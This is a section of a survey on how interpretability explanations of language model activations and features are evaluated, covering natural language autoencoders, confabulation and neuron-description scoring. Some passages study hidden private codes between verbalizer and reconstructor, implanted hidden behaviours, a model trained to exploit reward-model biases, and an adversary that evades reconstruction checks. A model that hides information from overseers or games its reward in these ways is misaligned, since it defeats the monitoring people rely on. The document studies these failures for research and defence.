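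## Experiments on whether good reconstruction means true explanations

In principle, an NLA can reconstruct activations well from false text, and several experiments have tested how much trained NLAs do this. Some reword explanations or change single claims, and others train NLAs on text that is false from the start.

### Rewording, deleting and altering claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their own NLAs for steganography, meaning information that passes from the verbalizer to the reconstructor without a reader noticing it. They paraphrased the explanations, translated them into French or reordered their bullet points, which should all preserve the meaning, and then measured the FVE again. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The reconstructor was therefore not relying much on the exact wording or the order of the bullet points.

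Two other rewrites lowered the FVE much more. One compressed the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make it coherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat these losses as clear evidence of steganography, because both rewrites remove information. That is reasonable, but the second result also implies that contradictory explanations reconstruct activations better than coherent ones.

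An example from Lek and colleagues suggests how this could happen. In the source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. An NLA for Qwen2.5-7B gave his name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell" in a single explanation. All three are wrong, but the last two resemble "Grizzell" in spelling. A reconstructor might combine several near misses into a better estimate than any one would give.

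Dingeto ran similar tests on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using a different score. It is based on the cosine similarity between the rebuilt activation ĥ and the original h, after centring, and it is rescaled so that 0 is the average similarity to a mismatched activation (the floor):

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

Unaltered explanations scored 0.84, which is not the same as an FVE of 0.84. Altering them had these effects:

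| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Mask function words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Substitute synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the individual words | 0.32 |
| Mask content words | 0.04 |

The score depends on what the content words mean and how they combine. Dingeto also gave the reconstructor the input text in place of an explanation, and the score was only 0.27. So copying the input would not have worked well with this reconstructor, partly because it was trained on explanations rather than raw passages. Copying is still a risk, because a verbalizer that drifted towards it would also train its reconstructor on copied text.

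These tests treat the explanation as a whole. To study single claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims from the explanations and compare them with the text. Claims about the theme were true more often than claims about names or details. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was noisy on individual texts, so the team describes the reconstructor as a weak verifier of single claims.

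They also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim from the final token appeared at the earlier positions. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Part of this effect may come from claims about themes, which are true more often and probably also recur more often. Repetition also does little to guard against systematic errors, since a verbalizer that tends to add Jungjong to any text about the Joseon court could add him at every token.

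Deleting a false claim also removes any useful hints in it. Dingeto's test is narrower. It changes the specific content of one claim c to a false alternative, leaves the rest of the explanation z alone and measures the drop in the score:

Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with c altered)

A claim is grounded if changing it lowers the reconstruction score by more than a threshold. Suppose an explanation scores 0.84, and changing "Jungjong" to "Sejong" lowers the score to 0.83. With a threshold of 0.05, the name is not grounded, because the reconstruction hardly depends on which king the explanation names.

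Dingeto applied this test to 1,517 specific claims in explanations of web text. At a threshold of 0.05, 2.1% of the claims were grounded, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. The edits had to be precise, because an editing model that often rewrote surrounding material inflated the share about sevenfold. The model Dingeto used for the final figures made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

The 98% of claims that failed the test aren't necessarily false, because a true claim can fail if other parts of the explanation supply the same information or if the reconstructor can't distinguish the true value from the alternative. Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because the score is insensitive. In a control that appended topics to explanations and ranked them by score, the score recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Dividing 2.1% by 0.28 gives 7.5%, still a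 small minority, but this is only a rough guide because the control differs from the claim-flip test.

In a separate test, about 75% of claims in randomly sampled explanations were false, and choosing the most truthful of five samples for each activation reduced this only to 69%. One possible reason is that the activations don't contain the details. Linear probes recovered the general subject of a text from a single activation with about 18% accuracy after correcting for chance, but specific facts with only about 6%.

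### Training on false summaries

A more direct test is to train an NLA on false text first, then see whether training it for reconstruction makes it more truthful. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner did this in 2026. They used the released code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B on a fifth of the usual number of documents. They varied only the summaries that Claude writes for the supervised first stage. A control run with normal summaries reached an FVE of 0.70.

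Two runs tested whether irrelevant material survives reinforcement learning. In one, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". The verbalizer learned to add the sentence to every explanation, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of that stage. In the other run, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did.

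The reason is probably the limit of 150 tokens per explanation. A sentence that is the same for every activation gives the reconstructor no useful information and takes up space that more helpful text could use. Training can therefore remove some biases that the first stage introduces. But it may not remove false text that varies with the activation, because that text can carry information.

For the main experiment, Zhang and Turner asked Claude to identify the features a language model would need and then write related statements that were entirely false. One passage advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art. In its summary, Claude wrote that the craft began in fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 unseen texts into claims and scored each claim from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Zhang and Turner call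 the average score the rate of plausible claims, because the judge compares the claims with the text and can't tell what the activation encodes.

| Summaries used at the start | FVE after first stage | Final FVE | Plausible claims after first stage | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA initially trained on false summaries almost caught up with the normal NLA in reconstruction, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. The normal NLA's claims became less plausible as its FVE rose.

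Zhang and Turner offer two explanations. The first is that a few true words account for most of the reconstruction quality. Claude usually quoted the end of the passage correctly even when told to write only falsehoods, and its summary of the arpilleras text correctly gave the last word as "wheat". NLA explanations for this model typically end with a paragraph about the last token. Earlier work had found that removing this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two has little effect. Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA on only the final paragraphs of Claude's summaries, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

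The second explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. Portuguese fishing villages, for example, are loosely related to the passage's real subject, Latin American textiles, and a reconstructor trained on many such pairs could learn to infer the real subject from the false one. Zhang and Turner compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model acquires another model's preferences by training on its seemingly unrelated output, such as lists of numbers.

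The first explanation has better support. If the last paragraph alone can bring the FVE to 0.67, the rest of the verbalizer's explanation may add only about 0.03, although a verbalizer restricted to one paragraph could also fit some wider context into it. A gain that small would make the FVE a poor guide for choosing an auditing tool, because an auditor already knows the last token. The second explanation is untested but likely, because the instructions were to write falsehoods related to the text. Training on summaries of unrelated passages with only the last token corrected could separate the two.

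The study covers one small model, but it shows that false wording can leave the reconstruction score almost unchanged in practice. This is close to the problem in Denamganaï's proof, where the score does not change at all.

### Private codes

With ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether a false claim is merely useless or carries hidden information. Dingeto therefore trained small language models from scratch on stories made from a template, so that the true content was always known. Each story had a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto took the activation after the name, place and object had appeared but before the activity and ending, so it could not contain those last two.

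NLAs trained on these activations with the standard recipe scored between 0.71 and 0.86 and confidently filled in every detail. For a story about Mia, a forest and a compass, the verbalizer wrote that Mia was at the market with a mirror, went on to paint and found a shell. This explanation scored 0.94. Changing the true name "Mia" lowered the score by only 0.01, but changing the false words "market", "mirror" and "paint" lowered it by 0.10, 0.11 and 0.14. The story had not yet reached the activity, so the reconstructor must have used "paint" as information about something else.

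False wording of this kind appeared in all five standard runs, across two types of story. In the affected slots, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 30 to 80 percentage points. To test whether the wording was a private code, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the pair's output. The grounded share in these slots fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims remained grounded. If the new reconstructor had just been worse, the true claims would have lost their effect too.

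Given this result, the rewording tests may well miss a code that depends on false content, though they can reveal one that depends on spelling or word order. A good paraphrase might turn "market" into "bazaar", and a translation would turn it into "marché", but the reconstructor could still decode the false place. Replacing the reconstructor can detect both kinds of code.

The evidence for private codes in released NLAs is weaker. Denamganaï found that a released reconstructor works almost as well with plain English written by an outsider as with its partner's explanations. Audrey Anurin, in work that Denamganaï summarises, gave one model's explanations to another model's reconstructor. This undid the equivalent of roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. The drop could come partly from private codes and partly from ordinary differences between the models.

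The template stories also make codes unusually easy to develop. The verbalizer always names one of twelve places, even when it can't read the place from the activation, so a wrong place can be used to encode other information. Free-form explanations offer more ways to convey that information truthfully. However, released NLAs also invent names and quotations, which could be used as codes too.

After attempts to reward the verbalizer for grounded claims failed, Dingeto tried changing the target model. The resulting method is RECAP, short for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors. It attaches small linear classifiers to one layer during training and has them predict chosen facts about the text. The target model learns to keep those facts easy to read because the classifiers' errors form part of its loss:

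total loss = language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss

Here w sets the weight of the second term. In the template stories, new probes then recovered the chosen facts perfectly, new NLAs stated them correctly nearly every time, and the private codes disappeared. The language-modelling loss rose by a negligible 0.001 nats.

The results were more modest on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. Dingeto used RECAP to make the presence of 64 common words readable. New probes detected these words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. (The AUC is the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one.) Of the words a new verbalizer stated, 44% were correct, up from 6%. Some false words still affected the reconstruction, so RECAP had not removed every code. A probe was more dependable than the verbalizer's text. It ranked the verbalizer's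 true claims above the verbalizer's false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP.

Dingeto also tested an adversary that inserts falsehoods while keeping the reconstruction score high, and probes on the RECAP model still detected most of the falsehoods.

RECAP protects only facts chosen in advance. For words outside the chosen set, the probes did no better than on an ordinary model. RECAP would therefore suit a developer with a short list of facts to monitor, but not an auditor looking for something unexpected. Its benefit also mostly disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers.

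### Whether confabulation grows with training

If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, further training should make explanations more truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this but found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Zhang and Turner found that explanations became less plausible. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and scored them at regular intervals.

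One language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, served as three separate judges. The utility judge receives only the explanation and answers questions about the source text, the passage that follows it or the target model's response. The source-support judge receives the text and the explanation, splits the explanation into claims and marks each as supported, contradicted or unsupported. It ignores predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation. The writing judge receives only the explanation and counts unclear wording, contradictions and needless repetition.

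The utility test includes a control for vague explanations. For a source such as "Alice lent Bob a book", the judge must identify who lent the book. It answers once using the correct explanation and once using the explanation of a similar text, such as "Bob lent Alice a book". The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the judge gives the right answer in the two cases. An explanation as vague as "someone lent a book" scores zero.

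This score rose from roughly 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4 within the first few hundred updates, so explanations became more specific to their source. But most of the increase came from the wrong explanation misleading the judge more. The benefit of the right explanation over no explanation grew only from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49.

Over the same training runs, the explanations also became less reliable and less readable. Lek and colleagues combined the two problems in one index:

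I(t) = ½ [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)]

R is the share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted, and D is the number of writing defects per explanation, each divided by its value before reinforcement learning. This index's correlation with FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma.

These correlations are less informative than they look, because any two quantities that rise steadily during the same run will correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other. The index also gives great weight to writing. By late in training, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose by at most 11 percentage points from an already high level, while writing defects increased by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation and at least doubled in some runs. So most of the increase in the index must come from worse writing.

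The level of confabulation is more worrying than its growth. In the four released NLAs that Lek and colleagues tested, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, yet the utility judge could still classify the source text correctly 79% to 86% of the time. Both can be true because most classification questions concern broad properties such as topic, sentiment or tense, which an explanation can convey even if it gets names and quotations wrong.

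None of the three groups tested why their findings on confabulation during training differ, but one possible reason is how they treated bad writing. Zhang and Turner's judge gave nonsensical claims a score of zero, so plausibility could fall just because the text became garbled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw writing quality decline, but their judge first extracted claims it could verify, which probably excluded much of the garbled text.

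The models and length limits differed too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied Claude models and allowed just under 500 tokens per explanation, while the other two groups used much smaller models and a limit of 150. A tight limit may favour names and invented quotations that pack several hints into a few words. The groups also used different language models as judges. These differences could explain why one study found a modest rise and another a roughly flat rate. None of the groups found that ordinary training on normal summaries made explanations more truthful.

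The FVE is also a poor guide for comparing NLAs of different models. Zhang and Turner report that the Opus 4.6 NLA had an FVE of 0.61, and that 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about entities and 24% of those about details were plausible. Their own NLA had a higher FVE, 0.70, but an overall plausibility of 7.6%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the Opus NLA had a lower FVE than their two Haiku NLAs but did best on four of five tests of how informative the explanations were.

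Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues' alternative based on noisy copies of the activation, kept most of the usefulness of ordinary training and reduced both kinds of defect:

| Target model | NLA | Classification accuracy | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released | 79.4% | 92.6% | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Retrained | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
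| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released | 84.7% | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Retrained | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Retrained | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

The improvement is consistent across the three models, but its cause is uncertain. Flow-NLA also scores explanations with a running average of recent reconstructors, while the ordinary recipe uses the current one. Lek and colleagues warn that other differences between the runs limit what the comparison can show about the new objective. Flow-NLA mostly kept the share of unsupported claims from rising above its level after the supervised first stage of training. That level was already high, which suggests that much of the confabulation comes from that stage.

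### Whether a higher score helps to find hidden behaviour

An auditor might tolerate false details if better reconstruction made explanations more likely to mention behaviour that a model is hiding. One condition for this is that the reconstructor uses such mentions, since otherwise training would not reward the verbalizer for writing them. Sood's audit, as Denamganaï describes it, tests this condition by appending a sentence to an explanation and checking whether the reconstructor uses it. Sood also builds probes for one question at a time, which help to show whether information is missing from the activation or only from the explanation.

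Anurin tested whether NLAs reveal hidden behaviours that researchers had implanted in models. According to Denamganaï, Anurin found that reinforcement learning raised the FVE while the explanations' success at revealing these behaviours declined or fluctuated. Anurin attributes much of the reconstruction quality to common-sense summaries of the preceding prompt. Such a summary can describe the conversation well without mentioning a behaviour that doesn't appear in it.

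Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a more favourable trend in a model trained to exploit the biases of its reward model. Explanations generally mentioned this objective more often as training went on, but mentions also spiked about halfway through, which the researchers could not explain. An auditor who picks the checkpoint with the highest FVE could therefore miss one whose explanations reveal more.

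## Predicting where a neuron or feature will be active

A description of a neuron or feature covers its behaviour across many texts, so researchers can test it on text the explainer never saw. A person or a language model predicts from the description alone where the component will be active, and the researchers compare the predictions with the recorded activations. This test is older than NLAs and avoids the problem of private codes, but it has other weaknesses, mostly from the choice of test passages.

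### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the test as simulation scoring. A simulator, also GPT-4, receives one of GPT-4's neuron descriptions and a new passage, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the predictions â, calculated over all tokens in all the test passages together:

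r = cov(a, â) / (σₐ · σ_â)

Here cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and the σs are standard deviations. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the truth score about 0. The scale of the predictions doesn't matter, so a simulator that always predicts half the true activation still scores 1.

According to Feldhus and Kopf, only 1,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or about 0.3% of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did.

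A low score is hard to interpret. The neuron may not follow any simple pattern, the description may miss the pattern, or the simulator may misapply a good description. *DECODE* (2026) describes a similar problem for SAEs, where one can't tell from a low score whether the SAE or the explainer failed.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to make a prediction for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced these predictions with yes-or-no questions. They reasoned that an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so whether it is active matters more than how strongly.

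In detection, a language model called the scorer receives the description and five short passages in random order. It answers 1 for each passage that fits the description and 0 for the others. Fuzzing also marks some tokens in each passage, and the scorer judges whether every marked token fits the description. In one example from the scorer's instructions, the description is of words for American football positions. A passage about line coaches has "about" and "men" marked, so the right answer is 0, even though the passage is about football.

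Paulo and colleagues compared ways of writing descriptions by testing each feature on 100 passages where it was active and 100 where it was not. The active passages came in equal numbers from each tenth of the range of activation strengths. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, the accuracy is the same as the balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of active passages answered 1 + share of inactive passages answered 0)

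With the standard settings, the median feature scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Randomly chosen descriptions scored 0.51 on both, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The table compares the three scores. The costs are for scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with Llama 3.1 70B. The last column gives each score's rank correlation with people's ratings of 81 descriptions.

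| Score | What the scorer decides | Cost | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How active the feature is at each token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are ones that activate the feature | $676 | 0.69 |

The same description can score very differently on different methods. A description of verbs that connect a subject to further details about it, typically in formal or descriptive writing, scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the scorer could recognise the right verbs when they were marked. It scored only 0.43 on detection because almost any passage contains such verbs. A description of web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. Recognising a marked web address was easy, but the simulator also had to predict which parts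 of the address activated the feature.

### Rare features and balanced tests

Equal numbers of active and inactive examples make a test cheap, but they can make a description look much more precise than it is. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 1,000. A scorer using its description flags 90% of the tokens where the feature is active, and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Recall is the share of active tokens that the scorer flags, here 90%. Precision is the share of flagged tokens on which the feature really is active:

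precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

Here r is the recall, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the share of test tokens on which the feature is active. Suppose a balanced test (p = 0.5) has 100 active and 100 inactive tokens. If the scorer flags 90 of the active tokens and 5 of the inactive ones, its precision is 90/95, or about 95%.

In ordinary text, p is 0.001, so 100 out of 100,000 tokens activate the feature. The scorer flags 90 of them, along with 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 tokens. The precision is 90/5,085, or about 1.8%. The description, its recall and its false-alarm rate are the same in both cases.

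The description still carries some information, because a flagged token is about 18 times as likely to activate the feature as a random one. But about 98% of flagged tokens don't activate the feature.

For this description to reach a precision of 50% in ordinary text, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%. This 55-fold reduction would raise its balanced accuracy only from 92.5% to 95.0%. A hundred inactive examples are also too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.09% from one of 0.5%, since both would usually produce no errors. Paulo and colleagues found that most features were active on less than 0.1% of their dataset, so this example is not extreme.

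The choice of inactive passages matters as well as their number. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but random inactive passages rarely contain the word, so the test would seldom reveal the error. Passages with "stop" in other contexts would reveal it. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding such passages among those that activate similar features.

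Near misses would also help with duplicate descriptions. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) shows that if two features share a description and are active on the same test passages, detection must give them the same score. A high score therefore doesn't show that a description distinguishes its feature from others.

### Testing only the strongest activations

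Simulation scoring has a related problem. Its standard test set mixes random passages with the passages that activate the neuron most. This top-and-random sampling saves money, because a small sample of only random passages would usually contain no activity to predict. But explainers also tend to work from the strongest examples, so the test gives extra weight to the part of the neuron's behaviour the description is most likely to get right.

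Suppose a description covers 95% of the strongest tenth of a feature's activations and 40% of the rest. A test on only the strongest tenth would give a recall of 95%, but recall over all activations would be 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 40%, or 45.5%.

In an example from Paulo and colleagues, the explainer used the strongest passages to describe one feature as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. Given a wider sample, it also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. This wider description scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74 for the narrow one. A wider sample doesn't always help. For a feature related to food and leftovers, the strongest passages led to a good description (0.89), but a random sample led to a vague one about prepositions and articles (0.54).

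*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that simulation scores were significantly lower on random passages alone than on the usual mixture of top-activating and random passages. SAE features still scored better than the baselines on random passages, so the mixture inflated the scores but did not account for their advantage.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, directly tested the highest-scoring of OpenAI's descriptions. They counted about 1,700 neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8 and sampled 300 of them. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence. If the description was accurate, the neuron should have been active on all of these. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron,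 and GPT-3.5 judged whether this text fitted the description.

On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions (precision). A neuron described as "days of the week", for example, was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The descriptions covered 50% of the text that activated the neurons (recall). The mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons.

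These descriptions were therefore partly right but much less accurate than scores above 0.8 suggest. The simulation score and F1 had a correlation of −0.1, so the simulation score didn't help identify the best of the 300 descriptions. All 300 neurons came from the top 0.6% by simulation score, so the score may still be useful over its full range. Huang and colleagues also intervened on the neurons and found little or no evidence that the model used them as described.

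They explain the gap with a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". The simulation test they describe uses five passages where the neuron is most active and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages does. The incorrect description would therefore get a perfect score in nearly every test.

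### Checking whether a metric notices wrong labels

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 metrics by damaging correct labels and checking whether the score fell. Their example is a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" has perfect recall because it covers every pet, and "dog" has perfect precision because every dog is a pet. A metric that measures only recall or only precision therefore can't identify "pet" as the best description.

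Two checks test whether a metric's score falls when a description is too narrow or too broad. The missing-labels check removes half of the positive labels at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels check doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, to imitate a description that is too broad. A metric passes if its normalised score drops by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both on real neurons and on simulated ones whose activations match a concept perfectly.

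The table shows how often the score fell for real neurons in image and language models:

| Metric | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% |

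The two correlation rows use the same formula. It passes on a uniform sample, but top-and-random sampling makes it much less sensitive to overly broad descriptions.

The failures occur mainly because most concepts are rare. If a description perfectly matches a feature that is active on one token in 1,000, doubling the positive labels produces one false alarm for every true case, which cuts precision from 1 to 0.5 and F1 from 1 to 0.67. But the false-alarm rate is still only 0.1%, so balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9995, a smaller drop than the check requires. For simulated neurons active on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra-labels check.

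Oikarinen and colleagues got almost the same results when they replaced the random extra labels, which are an artificial kind of error, with real broader categories. They also tested how well each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones for neurons with known functions, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. Correlation on a uniform sample did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.80 for balanced accuracy and 0.66 for correlation on a top-and-random sample.

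A metric should pass both checks, but passing them doesn't make it reliable in every respect. The metrics that pass also require more passages, because a rare feature may not appear even once in a small uniform sample. This may be why balanced tests remain common. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, tests each neuron on ten active and ten inactive passages. Its sparse model scores 0.866 and an ordinary dense one 0.565. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference, but it doesn't show how precise the descriptions would be on ordinary text.

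### High scores without reading the description

A scorer could also do well by exploiting how the test was built. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for such shortcuts in public test data, including fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE features.

The software for these tests marks tokens by different rules in active and inactive passages. In an active passage, it marks only tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's highest. In an inactive passage, it marks as many tokens as have any activation, however weak, in a typical active passage. As a result, inactive passages for GPT-2 features average 3.6 marks, while active passages average 1.9.

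Chen wrote a rule that counts the marks and ignores both the description and the text. It answers yes whenever the count differs from the number used for inactive passages. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models given the descriptions. The rule needs the number used for inactive passages in advance, but a version that doesn't need it scored 0.902 on new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

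A simulator can also score well without using the explanation when passages are centred on the strongest activation. In 91% of the active Neuronpedia passages, the peak was at the middle token. Always predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gave a simulation score of 0.73.

The language models do not seem to have relied on the number of marks. When Chen gave active and inactive passages the same pattern of marks, the accuracy of counting marks fell to chance, but Llama 3.1 70B still scored about 0.86. Random descriptions scored close to chance in Paulo and colleagues' tests, which also suggests that scorers use the description. Chen's results show that a score of 0.84 means little until researchers know what a rule that ignores the description would score on the same test, but they don't show that published rankings of features are wrong.

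Another weakness of OpenAI's original data is that a simulator can earn much of its score by distinguishing active passages from random ones. For 400 of the neurons, GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.16 with the true activations, while a predictor given only each passage's average activation would have scored 0.29. A good description should identify the right kind of passage, but a score earned this way doesn't show that the description identifies the right tokens.

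To remove the position shortcut, Chen cut new passages so that the peak could fall anywhere. On these passages, Jev, a commercial model, had a simulation score of 0.33 with the real descriptions and 0.01 with descriptions from other features. Comparing real descriptions with shuffled ones takes little extra work and gives much better evidence than a score alone.

### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

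Even an accurate description may reveal little about what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia models, a family of open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on versions of these models with random weights, which can't have learned anything about language. One version kept only the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and others had no trained weights.

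They sampled 100 features from each SAE, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and scored them by fuzzing. The scores for trained and random models were similar. As a further control, they replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, so that the same word had a different input each time it appeared. This control scored much lower, so the test could distinguish structured features from unstructured ones.

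Features from random, untrained models score well because these models still preserve the identity of the input tokens. One such feature was active on the word "trainers" and another on "papers". It is easy to describe features like these correctly and to predict where they will be active. A high average score is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, even when the descriptions are true.

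Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but in random models they mostly remained tied to one or a few. The usual average score doesn't reflect this difference in abstraction. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but fixed some of the SAE's components at random values, or kept them close to random starting values, and trained the rest. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, although this comparison comes from a single run. A completely random SAE scored much lower in Paulo and colleagues' tests, at 0.55 on fuzzing. A high score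 therefore requires some training but may not require learning good feature directions.

### Patterns that change with the dataset

A description can also be correct for one dataset and wrong for another. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found this in BERT, an early language model from Google, and called it an interpretability illusion. The passages that most strongly activated a neuron could share a clear pattern in one dataset and a different pattern in another. For instance, a neuron that responds to lists of dates might seem to represent battles if the researcher looked only at military history. Testing the description on new passages from the same dataset wouldn't reveal the error, because those passages would also be about military history.

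van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much scores depend on the dataset and other choices. They scored about 250 SAE features per experiment in two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value near 1 means that the same features score well each time, and a value near 0 means that the ranking is mostly noise. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

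| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random sample of active passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection was the most stable method overall. Rewording a description also had little effect on its simulation and detection scores, which suggests that these scores depend on the description's meaning. Rewording did affect fuzzing scores, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone.

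Some variation between datasets is legitimate, because a feature for programming syntax should behave differently on Wikipedia and on code. But rankings were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general text collections. With simulation scoring, the top ten features on the Pile and the top ten on C4 overlapped less than chance would predict.

The intraclass correlation can be low even when each feature's score changes only a little, because small errors can reorder features that differ little in quality. Average scores were much steadier, with Pythia's mean detection score between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four datasets. An average could therefore be usable even when the ranking of individual features is unreliable.

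However, researchers often use average scores to compare SAE designs, and the differences between designs were small too. The design accounted for at most 11% of the variation in scores, while for detection on Apertus the dataset alone accounted for 50%. A small advantage for a new SAE on one dataset and one random sample is weak evidence that it is better.

Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing scores agreed best with people's ratings under one set of conditions. Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the scoring under different conditions, so their results don't contradict that finding.

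### Alternatives to predicting activity from a description

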